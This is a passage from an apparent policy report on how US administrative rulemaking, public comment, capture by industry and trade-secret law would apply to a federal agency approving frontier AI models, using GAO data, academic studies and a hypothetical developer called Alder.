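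Workplace safety rules take even longer. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months, including three years and three months after the proposal. A standard for scaffolds on building sites took 19 years.

OSHA has an unusually hard job because it regulates nearly every industry, and courts require it to show that a standard addresses a significant risk and is feasible in each industry it covers. If it surveys employers, designing the survey and getting White House approval takes at least a year. A formal panel of small businesses adds about eight months. The agency's leaders typically stay for about three years, and new ones tend to change its priorities. An AI agency would have far fewer companies to study but the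 same turnover among its leaders.

A 60-day comment period would be only about 4 percent of a four-year rulemaking. Reading and answering the comments takes longer, though two of the EPA rules in GAO's sample went from proposal to final text in six months.

A fast rule may not survive in court. OSHA took only 15 months to issue its fastest standard, which set new exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants at once. A federal court then struck it down because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at the existing limit. An AI agency that set pass marks for twenty dangerous capabilities in one rule might face a similar objection.

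### The argument over ossification

Scholars disagree about how far the law itself causes these delays. McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) gave the best-known account of ossification, the claim that procedural duties and court review have made rulemaking so slow and costly that agencies avoid it. McGarity argued that notice and comment had come to require so many extra analyses and outside reviews that it no longer looked clearly better than deciding matters case by case. He also saw agencies turning to methods that gave the public less say. In later Senate testimony, however, he praised the basic procedure for letting people take part in making policy.

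Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) checked the claim against 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules from the Interior Department between 1950 and 1990. It compared the years before and after the mid-1970s, when ossification had supposedly set in. The department's yearly output of rules rose by more than half in the later period. Most rules became final within a year of being proposed, and the great majority within two. Later rules took only a little longer than earlier ones. A 2010 study by the same scholars, of rules from across the government between 1983 and 2006, also found little sign of ossification.

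In the 1980s the Fish and Wildlife Service regularly published more than 50 proposed rules a year. By the end of the decade most of them came under the Endangered Species Act, which requires the service to decide which species to protect. This is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that an agency can run dozens of narrow dockets a year if it is deciding much the same question in each.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had started measuring too late in the process. He cited a study of 90 EPA rules that found an average of four years' work before the proposal and a year and a half after it. He also said that nobody thinks routine rules are slow. He saw the problem in the hundred or so rules a year with large economic effects, although he admitted that nobody had studied those systematically.

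Pierce also explains why drafting takes so long. Courts may reject a final rule that its proposal did not foreshadow, so an agency has to nearly finish the rule before it asks for public comment. The 4 percent figure therefore understates how much time public comment adds, because the duty to take comments, as courts enforce it, also accounts for some of the years of drafting.

For AI, the time needed would depend on the rule. The first standards for frontier models would be the kind of contested, expensive rule Pierce has in mind, and they could easily take years. A yearly adjustment to one number in those standards would be more like an ordinary Interior Department rule, and the agency could probably finish it in about a year.

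For contrast, Pierce describes the regulation of mid-nineteenth-century steamboats, whose boilers often exploded. In 1852 Congress created a board of inspectors that could make safety rules and license the people who ran the boilers. The only procedure the board had to follow was to give reasons for each action, and no federal court could review its decisions. By Pierce's account, it had done everything necessary within five years. This gives some support to requiring an agency to give reasons without requiring a comment period. But even with almost no required procedure, the board took up to five years, which is a long time in AI.

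### The reporting rule of 2024

The closest precedent for a frontier AI rule is one that the Commerce Department proposed but never finished. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the department to define which models counted as the most capable and collect reports from the companies developing them. The department published its proposal on September 11, 2024, and accepted public comments until October 11. Companies would have had to report every quarter on the largest computing clusters and on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

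Nearly 15 months passed between the order and its revocation. The department spent more than ten of them preparing the proposal and one receiving comments, which left a little over three to finish the rule. The rule was modest, since it would have collected information from companies without requiring them to get approval. Without the comment period, the department would have saved a month and the work of reading the comments, and might just have finished in time.

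Finishing the rule might not have mattered. A final rule would not have lapsed automatically when Trump revoked the order, but his administration could have repealed it. Mark and Scher add that critics doubted whether the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the order, allowed it. That law is mainly about securing supplies for national defence.

The order did have one feature worth copying, a temporary reporting threshold. *Legal Considerations* explains that the threshold was 10²⁶ operations and applied until the department wrote its own definition, so companies knew which models to report on while the department was still drafting.

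### Faster routes and what they cost

An agency in a hurry can invoke the good-cause exception to skip notice and comment. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), as cited by Mark and Scher, agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice, though this includes rules that were exempt for other reasons. Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly. In 2004 a court accepted it for rules, issued more than a year after the September 11 attacks, that let the government revoke the licences of pilots it considered a security risk. Another court rejected it for the mask mandate on public transport during the Covid pandemic. A sudden jump in models' ability to attack computer networks might well qualify, but a routine model release probably would not, because new models are expected every few months.

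OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard at once if workers face grave danger, but it must replace the standard with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five of them at least in part. For the last of the nine, on asbestos, OSHA estimated that six months of lower exposure would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The court found the estimate too uncertain and said that this kind of analysis deserved the public scrutiny of notice and comment. An AI agency would have even less evidence, since it would be estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

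The Mine Safety and Health Administration has had more success with emergency standards. GAO found that the agency had issued five since 1987 and that nobody had challenged them in court. The agency must inspect every mine at least twice a year, so its staff know the industry well, and courts review its standards less strictly than OSHA's. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes stationing examiners at AI developers, which might give an AI regulator similar knowledge.

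An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency accepts comments afterwards. The Commerce Department has used this form for export controls on chips. One such rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Legal Considerations* cites an earlier chip rule, from October 2023, as a sign that agencies will waive the usual steps in an AI emergency. Congress has exempted export controls from notice and comment altogether, which weakens this evidence. An agency that licensed models under an ordinary statute would need good cause each time to skip notice and comment, unless Congress gave it the same exemption. Comments on an interim rule also arrive after companies have spent money on complying and officials have defended the rule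 in public.

Guidance is quicker still, but it isn't binding. A better option for AI may be a rule with a built-in method for updating it. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have fixed a computing threshold until 2027 and then let a state agency replace it. If the agency did nothing, the old threshold would have stayed in force. An earlier version also covered any model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so the definition would have kept up with more efficient training. With clauses like these, the public can comment once on the formula, and the agency can then apply it every year.

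Such a clause is limited because it lets an agency change only what the clause mentions. An agency with the power to adjust a computing threshold, for example, could not use that power to start regulating by how many AI agents a company runs at once. *Legal Considerations* points out that since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to spell out any wider power.

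Fast procedures also make it easier to remove rules. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to identify regulations that were unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions and to repeal them without public comment under the good-cause exception. If one administration adopts an AI safety rule in a week, the next may try to repeal it just as quickly. People who want AI rules to last therefore have a reason to accept a slower procedure.

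### How many reviews would be open at once

Suppose the agency already has its standards and takes comments on each model. If it finishes reviews as fast as new models arrive, the number of open dockets equals the number of releases per year times the average review time in years.

In an invented example, six developers each submit four models a year, so 24 models need a review.

| Reviews per year | Average review time | Dockets open at any time |
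|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 months | 6 |
| 24 | 1 year | 24 |
| 24 | 4 years, like an average rule in GAO's 2009 sample | 96 |
| 6, if the agency exempts minor updates | 3 months | 1.5 |

Each developer would have about one model waiting at any time if reviews took three months, and 16 if they took four years. Four-year reviews would also leave the agency approving models that hardly anybody still wanted.

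Adding a one-month comment period to a two-month review would raise the number of open dockets from four to six. The higher count makes the agency look busier than it is, because its staff have little to do on a docket until the comments arrive. The extra work comes from reading and answering the comments afterwards.

A shortage of staff delays approvals much more than a comment period does. If 24 models arrive each year and the agency can review only 20, the backlog grows by four a year. After five years, 20 models are waiting, and a new one waits a year before its review begins. Shortening the comment period would do little to shorten that queue. To stop the backlog from growing, the agency would have to hire about a fifth more staff or exempt at least four minor updates a year.

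### When a delay is worth it

A review is worth the wait if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the benefit people lose by waiting. The expected harm prevented is the chance that the model would cause serious harm without a review, times the size of that harm, times the share of it that the review would prevent. The benefit lost is the new model's monthly advantage over the old one, times the months of delay.

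Suppose the hypothetical Tamarack has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage without a review, and a review would prevent a quarter of the expected damage, or $50 million. Suppose also that Tamarack is worth $30 million a month more to its users than Alder's previous model. A review that takes a month and a half then costs them $45 million, so it is worth doing by a margin of $5 million. The table changes one figure at a time.

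| Change | Expected harm prevented | Benefit lost | Worth the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $45 million | Yes, just |
| The chance of harm is 0.1 percent | $5 million | $45 million | No |
| The damage would be $200 billion | $500 million | $45 million | Yes |
| The review prevents a tenth of the harm | $20 million | $45 million | No |
| Tamarack is worth $60 million a month more | $50 million | $90 million | No |
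| The review takes six months | $50 million | $180 million | No |

A review may be worth the delay even if its comment period is not. Suppose a deployment's expected harm is $200 million and each month of delay costs $30 million. If testing alone takes half a month and prevents 20 percent of the harm, it prevents $40 million of harm at a cost of $15 million. Adding a comment period takes another month and raises the share prevented to 25 percent. The extra month prevents another $10 million of harm but costs $30 million, so the agency would do better to skip the comment period.

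In this example, the comments would have to raise the share from 20 to 35 percent to justify a month's delay. They might do that if they revealed something as serious as the filters' failure in Welsh. Comments would also be worth having if they caused no delay, which is a good argument for publishing the first notice while the model is still in training.

People who agree on all the other figures can still disagree about the review if they disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. Other inputs depend on the kind of model. The review is worth less if Alder can switch Tamarack off after release, and more if Alder plans to publish the weights. If people would mainly use Tamarack to repair old software, delaying the release also causes harm, because attackers have longer to exploit its flaws.

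### Comment periods, deadlines and staff

Mark and Scher doubt that rulemaking suits AI because it involves so many steps. They list a White House review of the proposal, which can take 90 days, a comment period of 30 to 60 days or longer, and a second White House review of up to 90 days. If the agency wants standard information from ten or more people, it also needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. They say this clearance can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list for it add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt AI approvals from all these requirements, including notice and comment.

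Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, makes a broader case against procedure. He thinks lawyers are largely wrong to believe that strict procedures make agencies legitimate and protect them from capture by special interests. Too much procedure, he argues, can make agencies less legitimate and easier to capture. In his view, extra steps mostly help whoever would lose from government action, which is why Republicans in Congress keep proposing more. He would reconsider many of the demands that judges have added to notice and comment. "Administrative law could achieve more by doing less," he writes. He still wants some control over agencies, which Congress and the president can provide.

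Bagley's argument applies well to general AI rules, because developers can do as they like until a rule is finished, and those who oppose it gain from every extra month of procedure. It applies less well to the approval of individual models, because a developer waiting for approval is hurt by delay and will press the agency to hurry. Its rivals may press the agency to slow down.

Mark and Scher and Bagley are right that procedure takes time, but the comment period is a poor place to start cutting. Congress could set deadlines instead. A statute or a court set a time frame for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those nine took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. The deadlines probably don't explain the whole difference, because Congress excused OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine, and lawmakers may have stepped in mainly where the need was already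 obvious.

Staffing also affects how quickly an agency can finish a rule. OSHA usually assigns about five people to a new standard. In the late 1990s it assigned nearly 50 full-time staff, half its economists and seven or eight lawyers to a standard for ergonomics, which covers injuries from lifting and repeated movements. It finished the rule a year after proposing it, but work on other standards suffered, and Congress then cancelled the rule. An agency reviewing 24 models a year could not staff every review this way.

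The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for its first rules, less time than any of the 16 rules in GAO's 2009 sample took. Congress would already have settled some of the questions, which would save the agency time, but the agency would also need people. The EPA spent more than $13 million on outside experts, meetings and analysis for a group of seven drinking-water rules, nearly as much as CAISI's annual budget.

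Congress could also save time by cutting the White House reviews, which together can take 180 days, three times as long as a 60-day comment period. The reviews help agencies coordinate and can improve a rule, so they may be worth keeping for the first standards. Congress could waive them for yearly updates and keep the comment period, the only one of these steps in which the water utilities can give their views.

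## Who comments, and whether comments change decisions

The right to comment does little for the water utilities if the agency listens mainly to Alder. Anyone can file a comment, but writing one that an agency has to take seriously requires expertise, and a company with billions of dollars at stake can buy more of it. Most recent research on American dockets suggests that businesses benefit more from them than anyone else does. It is much less clear how far this amounts to regulatory capture.

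### How a company can capture an agency

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture, which covers every way in which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". It also explains that people expect capture in AI because the technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. But the definition is too broad for judging a procedure, because it would include a developer who persuades an agency to correct a faulty test, which is what comments are for. In the narrower sense, an agency is captured when it bends its decisions toward the interests of the companies it regulates. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, that a rule can match a group's wishes even when that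 group hasn't captured anyone.

Companies can influence an agency without commenting. They can lobby officials who are still drafting a proposal. *Ex Parte* (2014) calls this agenda building when companies try to get their own ideas into the proposal, and agenda blocking when they try to keep a subject out. For example, Alder might persuade the agency, months before any notice, to leave tests on pump software for a later rule. Companies can also hire officials. An examiner who hopes to work at Alder has a reason to be lenient with it, and a lobbyist who used to run the reviews knows which objections worry the staff. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) note that scholars have hardly studied the value of such insiders in agency policymaking.

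Companies can outnumber all other commenters in the docket. They can also overwhelm the agency with technical material that few others have the staff to follow, which the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture. A thousand accurate pages on how Alder measures its filters may still leave the utilities unable to find the page that matters.

Groups other than AI developers might also try to influence approvals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects pressure from groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and media companies, and argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. If an agency took comments on every model, a professional association could file comments to delay one that does its members' work.

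### What the studies of comments found

Comments are easy to count, but a count shows only who took part. Measuring their influence requires knowing what the agency would have done without them, which nobody can observe. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared what commenters wanted in almost 1,700 comments with the final versions of more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the rules, and they had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. A separate study of forty rules, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, while attention from the president did not. Frontier AI gets plenty of attention from Congress now, but a yearly update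 to a testing rule probably would not.

Comments also come late in the rulemaking process. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from drafting until after publication. Before it proposed a rule, the EPA had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, such as meetings, calls and letters, and 0.7 with public-interest groups. One EPA official had told an earlier researcher that the agency consulted companies because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". An official at one company described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation and giving it to the agency before the agency had really begun its own.

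After the proposal, industry sent an average of 35 comments on each rule and public-interest groups sent 2.4. Public-interest groups sent none on more than half of the rules. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant points per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of requests to weaken a rule and more than half of requests to strengthen one.

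These figures come closer to measuring influence, but Wagner and colleagues admit they have weaknesses. The EPA's replies generally don't name industry commenters, so the researchers assumed that every weakening change came from industry. They could not reliably tell large changes from small ones, and their coders often disagreed about the changes that favoured public-interest groups. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, to leave room for concessions. The imbalance in early contacts is much harder to dismiss, though it also shows access rather than results.

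Wide public interest doesn't necessarily correct the imbalance. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, studied comments on the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Congress passed it in 2010 and left regulators to define the banned trades. Before the regulators proposed anything, a council of them asked for comments and received about 8,000, of which 91 percent were versions of one form letter from a group of campaigners. Another 515 came from individuals writing in their own words. Half of those were under 50 words long, and the shortest was just "regulate". The longest comment, from a securities industry trade association, was 19,500 words. The individuals were furious with the banks but gave the regulators no practical help in deciding which trades to ban.

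Krawiec also examined the agencies' logs of their meetings and calls about the rule. Banks, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for about 93 percent of the contacts. She says the contacts are evidence of attempted influence but leaves open whether the attempts succeeded.

Lobbyists get another chance to change a rule when the White House budget office reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 reviewed regulations and found that more lobbying went with more changes to the text, particularly when only business groups lobbied. They did not find the same effect for public-interest groups, but The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020) notes that those groups lobbied alone in only a handful of cases, so the comparison is weak. It adds that the president's staff have already had many chances to shape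 a rule before this review, so a late change is more likely to reflect the lobbying. Lobbyists' likely influence at this stage is one more reason to waive White House review for routine updates to an AI rule.

The largest study, a draft paper titled *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024), covers 264,709 comments from 239 rulemakings at seven agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. Twelve percent of commercial banks commented at least once, compared with 2 percent of credit unions. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment than poorer ones of the same kind. The researchers measured success by looking for ten-word phrases that appeared in a comment and in the final rule but not in the proposal. Wealthier companies got more of their words into the final rules, though the pattern for non-profits was less clear. Legal and technical sophistication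 seemed to explain a large share of the advantage, while campaign donations did not.

One of the highest-scoring comments came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group. The group pointed out that a rule on banks' investments did not cover investments by their top employees, and the regulators extended the rule to include them. A group without a bank's money can evidently get a rule changed if it knows the subject well enough.

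Shared wording is an imperfect sign that a comment succeeded, because a final rule's long preamble also discusses comments the agency rejected. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. Some of the wording that final rules share with wealthy companies' comments may therefore come from passages explaining why the agency rejected those comments.

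In *Lobbying with Lawyers*, Libgober and Carpenter looked at share prices rather than the wording of rules. When the Federal Reserve made an announcement about a rule, shares of banks that had commented did somewhat better than shares of banks that had not. The researchers estimated the total gain at $7 billion for the period after the financial crisis. Investors apparently thought the commenters had won something, but banks that expect to benefit from a rule may also be more likely to comment on it.

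The results are not uniform. Carpenter and colleagues mention research by their co-author Steven Rashin, who examined thousands of comments on securities rules and found no clear link between a commenter's resources and its success.

On balance, there is good evidence that businesses have more influence than other commenters, and early access and expertise probably explain much of the difference. The evidence that this makes rules worse is weaker, since an agency may drop a requirement because it would not have worked.

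For AI, these findings are a stronger argument against taking comment on each model than against taking comment on general rules. An agency reviewing Tamarack would have to talk to Alder for months before publishing anything, since only Alder can supply the model. If an agency proposed four general rules in a year, a public-interest group that can write four serious comments a year could respond to all of them, but it could respond to only four of the 24 model reviews in the earlier example. Comment might work better for AI because developers are rivals, and one may expose another's weak tests. But the bankers Krawiec studied also had competing interests, and they were more united than the press had suggested.

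### What happened in AI consultations

Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in AI policy, where companies overwhelm agencies with technical sources. They analysed the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal AI dockets, many of which asked for information rather than proposing a rule. Comments from universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as much research. Under information capture, company comments should have cited the most sources. Trade associations cited more law and more government documents than individual companies did, so companies may rely on them to cite those sources.

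Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the charge of information capture. That seems right, but citations are a narrow measure. A developer reporting its own test results doesn't need to cite anyone, and those results may be the evidence the agency depends on most. The study also can't show whether any comment changed a decision.

The biggest of these consultations was for the White House's AI Action Plan in early 2025. It drew 10,068 comments, 755 from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Nearly all the individuals were worried about companies infringing copyright when they train AI. The plan, published on July 23, did not mention copyright. It also left out a national privacy law and limits on high-risk uses, which many organisations had requested,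 but it adopted popular requests for more energy, data centres and AI education. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that the technology industry generally wanted minimal regulation and that hardly any company apart from Anthropic pressed for safety.

The plan resembles what industry asked for, but the comments may have had little to do with that. President Trump had ordered a plan to secure American dominance in AI before anyone commented, and some of its priorities, such as the campaign against "woke AI", interested few of the organisations. Because this was a request for information and not a proposed rule, the White House did not have to respond to the comments. In a rulemaking that dealt with copyright, an agency would have had to explain why it rejected the most common complaint in the docket.

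Who responds also depends on how a government asks for comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares AI consultations in three countries, found that individuals made up 36 percent of respondents in Australia. For the Action Plan, the figure was over 90 percent.

California's privacy agency narrowed its rules on automated decision-making after public comment. The version it formally proposed in November 2024 covered software that substantially helped a person make decisions such as whom to hire. The final rules of September 2025 cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they drop provisions on targeted advertising. Businesses had asked for changes of this kind, but so had Governor Gavin Newsom, in an April 2025 letter to the agency. Comparing the two versions can't show whose request the agency was responding to.

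The European Union had independent experts draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers how to comply with the EU's AI Act. About a thousand people and organisations took part, and the experts published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to a list of risks they only had to consider. Critics could object to that change because both drafts were public, but the drafts did not show who had asked for it.

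Interviews can reveal influence that leaves no written record. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on American AI policy how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Seventeen opinions can't establish how much influence companies have. But if the experts are even roughly right, the most important route is agenda-setting, which a comment period hardly affects because officials have already chosen the subject by the time they publish a proposal.

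### Mass, false and AI-written comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced more than 8.5 million, many under the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student opposed to the repeal had used software to send more than 7.7 million under invented names.

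This did less damage to the decision than one might expect from the numbers, because agencies don't decide by counting comments. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. A campaign might still work indirectly, by persuading members of Congress to pressure the agency. *Policy Influence* finds that coalitions do better when they bring in more legislators, but also that legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public-interest groups run most mass campaigns.

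Language models make fake comments harder to spot because they can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a fairly primitive model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of the docket until he withdrew them, and people he tested could not tell them from comments written by humans. Honest commenters may use the same tools. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that by late 2024 people were using AI to help write about 18 percent of the text in consumer complaints to the federal government about financial companies. An agency that rejected every comment with signs of AI would lose many genuine ones.

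The greater danger to an AI docket is probably a few hundred convincing fake comments. A rival of Alder's could have AI agents write 300 different technical objections to Tamarack, each plausible and each from a supposed small business. Because the agency has to reply to every significant point, its staff would need weeks to check them, and any they missed could turn up later in a lawsuit. This kind of information capture used to require a large legal department but may soon be possible for anyone with a subscription to an AI service.

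The same tools could help the commenters who now have the least influence. If wealthy companies succeed mainly because their comments are legally and technically better, a model that drafts such comments for a small-town water utility removes part of their advantage. The utility would still have to supply the facts, such as which pumps it owns, and a fake utility would have to invent them. An agency could therefore ask anyone who makes a factual claim that would change the decision to provide a named contact and the underlying data, confidentially if necessary. It would not need to identify commenters who offer only arguments, because it can check an argument without knowing who made it.

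Agencies can also use AI to read comments. Carvão and colleagues had two language models classify comments on the Action Plan. Their classifications matched almost perfectly on the kind of organisation that wrote each comment and about 85 percent of the time on its general outlook. The researchers then ran the cheaper model on all 10,068 comments and had it discard those without meaningful policy input. It discarded 485, including one that began "AI has no place in the future of America." This may be reasonable for a study of policy proposals, but an agency would be unwise to copy it, because opposition to a technology is a view about policy even when it is badly expressed.

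Other shortcuts have similar problems. Tran and colleagues left out attachments shorter than two pages, since short comments rarely contain much evidence. That rule would have excluded a one-page letter reporting that Tamarack's filters fail in Welsh. Their language model also missed about a tenth of the sentences containing citations. Software with that error rate is useful for grouping duplicates and sending each comment to the right specialist, but a person should review anything it marks for removal. The agency should also publish its instructions to the software so that commenters can check whether it discarded their evidence.

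### The case for a public record

Much of the evidence against comment periods comes from dockets and published logs. Wagner and colleagues could count the EPA's contacts with industry because the agency had filed them, and Krawiec could do the same for financial regulators because they had chosen to publish theirs, though the law required neither the filing nor the publication. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* explains that the research on White House reviews also depended on a database of meetings.

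Nobody could do such a study of the government's current reviews of frontier models, because the government has withheld the records. The companies that commented on its draft framework may have had no improper influence, but outsiders cannot find out. Comparing an open procedure with a secret one by the evidence of capture will therefore always make the open one look worse than it is.

This is a strong reply to anyone who prefers confidential review because dockets favour business, but it does not show that publicity prevents capture. The financial regulators knew people would read their logs, and 93 percent of their contacts still came from one side. A docket can also make a settled decision look more open than it was. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, compared notice and comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised performance of something that happens elsewhere.

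### Remedies for unequal participation

The easiest remedy is a compulsory log of contacts. Under the voluntary system that Krawiec studied, the Federal Reserve often recorded what each side had argued, but other entries showed only that the parties had discussed the Volcker Rule. An AI statute should require the log to include the date, the people present, the subjects and any documents they handed over. The log should start when a developer first approaches the agency about a model, because a log that started with the public notice would miss the most important months. Officials could omit the details of an unfixed vulnerability and still record that a meeting took place. A log makes it possible to criticise one-sided access, but it does not bring other parties into the meetings.

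Paying for expertise would do more. Carpenter and colleagues suggest legal help and subsidies for poorer organisations, because wealthy organisations' advantage seems to come from their sophistication, though they caution that this depends on sophistication actually causing success. California already makes utilities pay the reasonable costs of outside groups that contribute substantially to decisions on utility prices. For AI, Congress could use developers' fees to fund a small public advocate's office with its own engineers and a right to meet officials before a proposal appears. This would directly address the gap Wagner and colleagues found. The head of the office should have a fixed term and funding that doesn't depend on the agency, or the advocate could be captured as well.

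The utilities can also look for allies. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar says that agencies respond more to coalitions that include different kinds of organisations. A joint letter from the utilities, a university laboratory and a software maker would probably have more influence than three separate letters, and it would cost almost nothing.

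Expert panels are better suited to technical standards. California appointed a group of academics and other specialists to advise it on frontier AI, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records more than 60 responses to its draft. Academia, business and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, a far better balance than the EPA's. But the group particularly sought expert views, so few ordinary people probably wrote in. Panels are also vulnerable to the influence over academic research that ten of Wei's 17 experts described. Members should therefore disclose their funding and explain in writing why they rejected the main criticisms.

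A citizens' assembly is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on who chooses to turn up. The organisers select ordinary people to match the population, let them question experts from all sides, and ask them for recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion before the 2018 referendum. No assembly could review each of 24 models a year that way, and its members would have little to add on whether a filter works. An assembly would suit the question that the FRONTIER Act leaves most open, which is how much catastrophic risk a model's benefits can justify. An agency could ask an assembly that question once, before drafting the general rule, and publish the answer with the proposal. Developers could still dispute the answer in their comments, but they would not have helped to write it.

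## What the public can see when models and tests are secret

A public advocate's office or a subsidised lawyer can help the water utilities only if there is evidence to examine. Suppose the agency's notice about Tamarack discloses only that the model passed its cyber tests and that the tests are secret. The utilities' engineer can reply that she is worried, but if the agency tested the wrong pumps, she has no way to point that out.

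### The duty to show the data

Federal appeals courts added a duty for agencies to publish their evidence, which Section 553 does not require. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the EPA had limited dust from new cement plants, relying on tests whose details manufacturers saw only after the rule was final. The court sent the rule back because an agency should not base a rule on critical data "known only to the agency".

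*United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977) concerned an FDA rule that set heat and salt requirements for smoked fish to prevent botulism. Processors had objected that the required heat would make whitefish unsaleable. The FDA neither answered them nor disclosed the science behind its figures, and the court refused to enforce the rule for whitefish. It held that hiding the basic data was "akin to rejecting comment altogether".

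*American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008) concerned Federal Communications Commission rules for internet service over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would drown out their signals. The commission published its staff's studies with parts blacked out. The court held that an agency may not "cherry-pick a study on which it has chosen to rely in part". By that reasoning, an AI agency that relied on a report of Tamarack's tests could not publish the report with the filters' failures blacked out.

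The duty is less secure than these cases suggest. In a separate opinion in the radio case, Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, wrote that it has little basis in the APA's text. Courts also developed the duty for rules, and approval of one model would be an order. Congress could address both problems by putting the duty in an AI statute, using wording from the Clean Air Act. Since 1977 that act has required the EPA to put the data behind a proposed rule in the docket when it publishes the proposal, and to explain its methods.

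### The law that protects a developer's secrets

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets or confidential commercial information unless the law authorises it. The penalties include dismissal and up to a year in prison, so an official who isn't sure whether a test score is covered will probably black it out.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside sources. For decades, most courts asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper requested records of how much each store took in food stamps. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it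 private and the government has promised to do the same. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency must still foresee some harm from disclosure before it can withhold the information, though courts differ over what that requires.

Almost everything a developer hasn't published would meet this definition. But the exemption generally does not cover results that government staff produce themselves. Alder has a weaker claim to keep Tamarack's score private if CAISI runs the test than if Alder runs the same test and hands over the result. This is a reason for the government to do some of the testing, provided it doesn't classify the results.

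*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) explains when the government has to pay for disclosing a company's data. Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety studies of its pesticides, and it argued that disclosing them would take its property. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but it judged the claim over each study by the law in force when Monsanto submitted it. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those studies could require compensation. After 1978, the statute allowed disclosure, and Monsanto had no claim over studies it submitted under those terms in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides.

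Congress should therefore set the terms of disclosure before the first developer applies. The 1978 pesticide terms are a fair model. They let people see health and safety data but protect manufacturing processes, and anyone who requests the data must affirm that they don't represent a multinational pesticide company. A similar requirement would let the utilities read Alder's safety results without giving them to Alder's rivals, though some requesters would lie about whom they represent.

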